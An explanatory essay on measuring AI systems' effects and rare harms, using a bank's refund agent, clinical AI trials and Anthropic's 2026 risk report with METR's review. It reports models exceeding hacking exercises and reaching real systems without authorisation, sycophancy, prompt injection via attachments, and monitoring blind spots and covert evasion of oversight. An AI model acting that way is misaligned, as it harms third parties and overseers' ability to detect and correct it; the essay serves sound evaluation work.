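A trial can produce the wrong result if the treatment of one group affects the other. Clinicians at Penda work alongside one another, and one reported that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Such spillover makes a useful tool look less effective. If the refund agent cuts failures from 1% to 0.8%, but half of that improvement spreads to the comparison group, the trial compares 0.9% with 0.8%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 132,000 cases per group instead of 35,000.

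Spillover can also make the agent look better than it is. If the agent passes its hardest cases to the staff who serve the comparison group, those staff have less time for their own customers, and the comparison group's results get worse.

The usual remedy is to randomise larger units, such as workers, branches or cities. In the Taobao trial, Alibaba randomised 647 workers instead of individual chats. Wang and colleagues found that workers whose standard chats went to the AI agent gave more attention to the chats it couldn't handle. If Alibaba had randomised chats, the same workers would have served both groups, and the comparison would have missed this benefit.

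Randomising larger units increases the design effect and doesn't prevent all spillover between groups. People who plan false refund claims may not adapt to the agent while only a random 5% of customers reach it. Randomising by city would reveal more of their response, but they can still share tips online with people in other cities.

### Withholding a system that might help

In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool had run in the background and produced several red alerts recommending closer examination, but the clinician was not shown them. Korom and colleagues concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the AI group also died after the tool produced red alerts, at a time when it did not reliably display them.

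A control group is justified mainly because nobody yet knows whether the system helps, and the second trial did not settle this. In a staged release most people have to wait anyway, and random selection is a fair way to choose who goes first. But the case for a control group is weaker when a silent alert concerns someone in immediate danger. Researchers could agree in advance that certain alerts will reach a clinician in either group, although this would reduce the measured effect.

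Independent oversight also helps. In the second trial, a safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The bank could set similar rules, restrict its trial to claims where either decision is acceptable, and repay any customer it finds the agent wrongly refused.

### Systems that change before the trial ends

At 10,000 requests a month, a trial of 70,000 requests takes seven months, and the vendor may replace the model twice in that time. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and published the results more than a year later. They describe them as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

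The bank can shorten a trial by using a tested surrogate outcome, such as complaints within 30 days. It can also test the service rather than a single version, by comparing staff with whichever version of the agent is current. The result is an average across versions, which is useful for deciding whether to keep the service but could hide one bad version.

A permanent comparison group would let the bank test each new version against staff working without it over the same weeks. Firms often give up the comparison group when a trial ends. Alibaba gave its AI agent to all workers the day after the trial ended. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 workers, after which Alibaba did the same. Once everyone has a system, the firm can no longer compare later versions with work done without it.

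### Harm that the average hides

A change that improves the average can still seriously harm a few people. Suppose the refund agent cuts failures from 1% to 0.7% for 95% of customers but raises them from 1% to 2.7% for the 5% who write in a second language. The overall rate still falls to 0.8%. At Alibaba, the chats whose ratings fell under the AI agent made up less than 10% of the total, and average quality across all chats barely changed.

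The bank can look for such harm by naming the groups it is worried about before the trial starts. With 35,000 customers in each arm, about 1,750 in each would write in a second language, and the formula requires about 980 to detect a rise from 1% to 2.7%. If the bank instead searches through 20 groups after the trial, it should expect about one to look significant by chance.

Even a result for a small group is an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says. The tool may have made a great difference to that child even if its average effect was small. But her account depends on what she would have done without the tool, which nobody observed.

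A trial can also miss a harm that nobody measures. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI ran randomised comparisons in which users seemed to like the new version. It later withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. None of its pre-release evaluations had specifically tracked sycophancy. The bank would make a similar mistake if it counted only complaints, so it should also have experts check a random sample of refunds from both groups.

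## How much evidence rare harms require

A randomised trial with 35,000 customers in each group can detect a fall in the refund agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.8%. It is nearly useless for detecting a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests, such as paying $50,000 to a fraudster. An agent that causes the harm at that rate has about a 70% chance of handling 35,000 requests without causing it.

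Suppose each case independently has a chance *p* of causing the harm. The probability of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the bank needs 300,000 cases without harm. At 10,000 requests a month, collecting them takes two and a half years. If one harm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank needs about 475,000 cases.

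The test also fails most agents that are safe enough. An agent that causes the harm once in 200,000 requests has half the rate the bank allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 requests without causing it. To have an 80% chance, the agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for the critical parts of an airliner is a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need about 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could confirm so low a failure probability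 with a feasible amount of testing. They found that this was also true of models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults.

Running separately written programs side by side, so that one can catch another's mistakes, doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion. But if 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli's companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates. To confirm independence, a tester would have to count joint failures, which takes as many cases as testing the whole system directly. A bank that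 uses a second language model to check its refund agent has the same difficulty, and two models trained on similar text probably share more mistakes than two programs written by separate teams.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate very high reliability in complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work alongside IEC 61508, an international safety standard, which recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

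A clean record supports only a modest prediction. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *n* clean cases the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half. Even after 300,000 clean requests, the chance that the bank's next 300,000 will all be clean is only about one half.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate for American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover it.

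### Why an agent's cases count for less

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but an agent's actions within a session depend on one another. If a customer's attachment contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them, many of its later actions in that session may be harmful. The design effect, which measures how much a trial must grow when one clinician sees many patients, applies here too. With 50 actions per session and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it is

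1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

so 300,000 actions count as about 28,000. The upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,300.

Counting sessions gives nearly the same answer. If none of the 6,000 sessions that make up the 300,000 actions contained a harmful action, at most about 1 session in 2,000 does. If a fifth of the actions in a bad session are harmful, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.2 implies for rare failures, then at most about 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. To bring that bound back to 1 in 100,000, the bank would need over 3 million actions.

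Copies of one model can also fail together. A hundred copies of the refund agent would all misread the same new invoice format on the same morning, whereas a hundred employees would make somewhat different mistakes. Estimating this kind of risk depends on how many different situations the agent has met, so more traffic doesn't help. If each day counts as one situation, a year without failures still allows a rate of up to about one bad day in 122, or three a year. On each of those days the agent might get every affected request wrong.

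The most serious weakness is that a failure nobody notices counts as a success. If the bank detects a share *d* of harms, then a record with no detected harm supports only

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With 300,000 cases and a detection rate of 10%, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If the bank doesn't know its detection rate, it can't bound the true rate. It could have experts check a random sample, but 2,000 decisions, all correct, would support a bound of only about 1 in 670.

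Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows that a harm can stay recorded as a success. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident in those transcripts. It dated from January, so it had been treated as an ordinary test for about seven months.

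Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That total is the wrong denominator for the rate of such incidents, because an automatic filter flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and without access a model couldn't have broken into anything outside the test. All four incidents also came from tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the internet connected, so they are closer to one failure of the test set-up than to four independent events. Because Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, the search could find only incidents that Claude could recognise.

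A detector can also stop covering some of what it is meant to monitor without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A lack of alerts during such a gap is not evidence that no misuse occurred.

### Looking for failures on purpose

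Testers can try to cause a rare harm instead of waiting for it to occur. They can write hostile requests, use software to search for inputs that produce the harmful behaviour, or put the agent in unusually demanding situations. This is the fastest way to find faults, and the bank should do it before any customer uses the agent.

Finding a harm in testing doesn't establish how often it would occur in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That rate, about one run in five, applies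 only to that exercise under those conditions. It shows that the model can behave this way and that the behaviour was not a freak event in that setting, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so in ordinary office work.

Failing to find harmful inputs with search software is also weak evidence of safety, because the software may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too early. When it does find a harmful input, that input may be so strange that no customer would ever send it.

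Importance sampling estimates a rate by testing risky cases more often than they occur and then weighting the results by how often those cases really occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 includes an attachment from the customer. If the agent handles 3,000 such requests without harm, the rate of harm among them is below about 1 in 1,000, so harm from attachments affects fewer than about 1 in a million requests overall. Reaching the same bound with a random sample of all requests would take about 3 million requests.

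The saving applies only to harm from attachments. The bank still needs 300,000 clean cases from the other 99.9% of requests before it can put the rate for all requests near 1 in 100,000. The method therefore works well only for dangers the bank has already identified.

### Forecasting from the worst requests in a test

An ordinary test collects one response to each request and counts the failures. A request that produces a harmful response 1% of the time will usually look as safe as one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance for each request, which they call its elicitation probability, and use the highest values to forecast what will happen among many more requests. The method has five steps:

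1. The tester draws a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the kind the model will receive in use.
2. For each request, the tester estimates the elicitation probability *p* by generating many responses and counting the harmful ones. For one specific harmful text, the tester can instead calculate *p* from the model's own word probabilities.
3. The tester converts each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
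4. Using only the ten highest scores, the tester fits a straight line between the score and the share of requests that score at least as high: ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. The tester extends the line to a share of 1/n, where *n* is the number of requests expected in use, and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the worst request in 100,000 should produce a harmful response about 2% of the time.

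Small chances of harm also add up across requests. If the same pattern held for every request, the chance of at least one harmful response among 100,000 requests would be about 50%. A test with one response to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no harmful responses.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for sets of 10,000 or more, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms into factors.

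| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 requests) | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but a minority of very bad ones seems to account for much of that error, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low creates false confidence. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

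Most of these results concern the probability of one particular text, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful wordings. In a smaller experiment with actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its responses. In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of how often such setup instructions would lead to the bad choice were off by a factor of about 11. The researchers acknowledge that answers to these questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

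The forecasts also come without margins of error, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests were sampled. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion, a factor of a million, would be untested. They also assumed that real requests resemble the test requests, an assumption that fails when fraudsters adapt.

It would also be expensive for a bank. Vendors of commercial models generally withhold the word probabilities, so the bank would have to run each request many times, with a simulated customer if the harm arises late in a conversation. To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would also need a grader whose false alarm rate is far lower than that. Still, a rising line is a useful warning. If the ten worst requests in a clean test produce a forbidden payment once in 50 runs, the bank knows that the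 clean result was partly luck and which requests to study first.

### What knowledge of the design can add

Evidence about how a system works can reduce the number of clean cases required. Suppose that before any testing, reviewers are 90% confident that the agent cannot cause a certain harm at all. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance that it causes the harm just once in 100,000 requests, since testing would expose a higher rate sooner. After *n* clean cases, the chance that the agent has the flaw is

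0.1 × e^(−n/100,000) / [0.1 × e^(−n/100,000) + 0.9]

This falls below 5% after about 75,000 clean cases, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the reviewers start at 50% confidence, they need about 294,000, so their knowledge of the design barely reduces the testing needed. If they start at 96%, they need no tests, and the conclusion depends entirely on their initial opinion.

The starting confidence therefore needs a justification that someone else can check. Showing that simple code outside the model makes the harm impossible is a better justification than saying that the developers are careful. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing critical systems so that engineers can analyse them, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways and a structure that suits mathematical proof.

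For the refund agent, that could mean a payment limit in the bank's own software. The bank can test the limit with 30,000 forbidden payments in an afternoon, and a programmer can read all of its code. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment at most once in 10,000 requests, and the limit fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, forbidden payments get through at most once in 100 million requests.

That multiplication again requires independence, which is reasonable to expect here because the limit doesn't depend on what the customer writes. A lie that fools the agent has no effect on the limit. Independence would fail if the agent could split a $50,000 payment into a hundred small ones, so the limit should apply to each customer's daily total. Harms that simple code can't define, such as misleading a customer about her right to appeal, can't be limited this way.

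### A record without a catastrophe

This problem is most extreme for AI developers, because they want to rule out events that have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so help to cause a catastrophe. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment.

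A count of past catastrophes could not support either rating. If a dangerous tendency belongs to a model as a whole, millions of conversations with that model count as only one case. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, and the next model is comparable to them, the record alone is still consistent with a 26% chance that the next model will cause one.

Anthropic therefore argues from several kinds of evidence. Its report makes eight claims, of which these carry most of the argument:

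- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight.
- The misbehaviour it knows about has a low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way the company trains its models, and its alignment tests.
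- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts has a low expected harm, and monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The first claim matters most, because a clean record is evidence of safety only if misbehaviour would have shown up. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before monitoring begins. A clean record reduces that chance to about 1% if monitoring would have exposed a dangerous model 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if monitoring would have exposed it 20% of the time.

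Part of the case for the controls is that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts is 97%. But if all ten fall into a blind spot in the monitor, the chance is zero. The argument also doesn't cover an irreversible harm that takes only one attempt. Anthropic treats irreversible harms under a separate claim.

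The limitations it lists concern the same weak points. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

METR responded in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence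 suggested.

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it, because unwillingness to do harm is much harder to measure than limited capability. A model that can't complete a long, difficult task will fail at it repeatedly, so a tester can measure that limit directly. But a model that never misbehaves looks the same as one that misbehaves rarely or secretly.

The review is fairly limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's information. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says the published review has no redactions, and that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and methodology but did not change any conclusions.

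Neither the company nor its reviewers had an agreed test to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science isn't yet ready to support the auditing of AI companies that people are discussing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Calling a risk "low", for example, gives no rate that later events could contradict.

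An argument from limited capability also becomes weaker as models improve. Anthropic's assessment covers its models as of 15 July 2026, and the company has since released newer ones, whose capabilities someone has to measure again. Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the case for low risk will depend on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.
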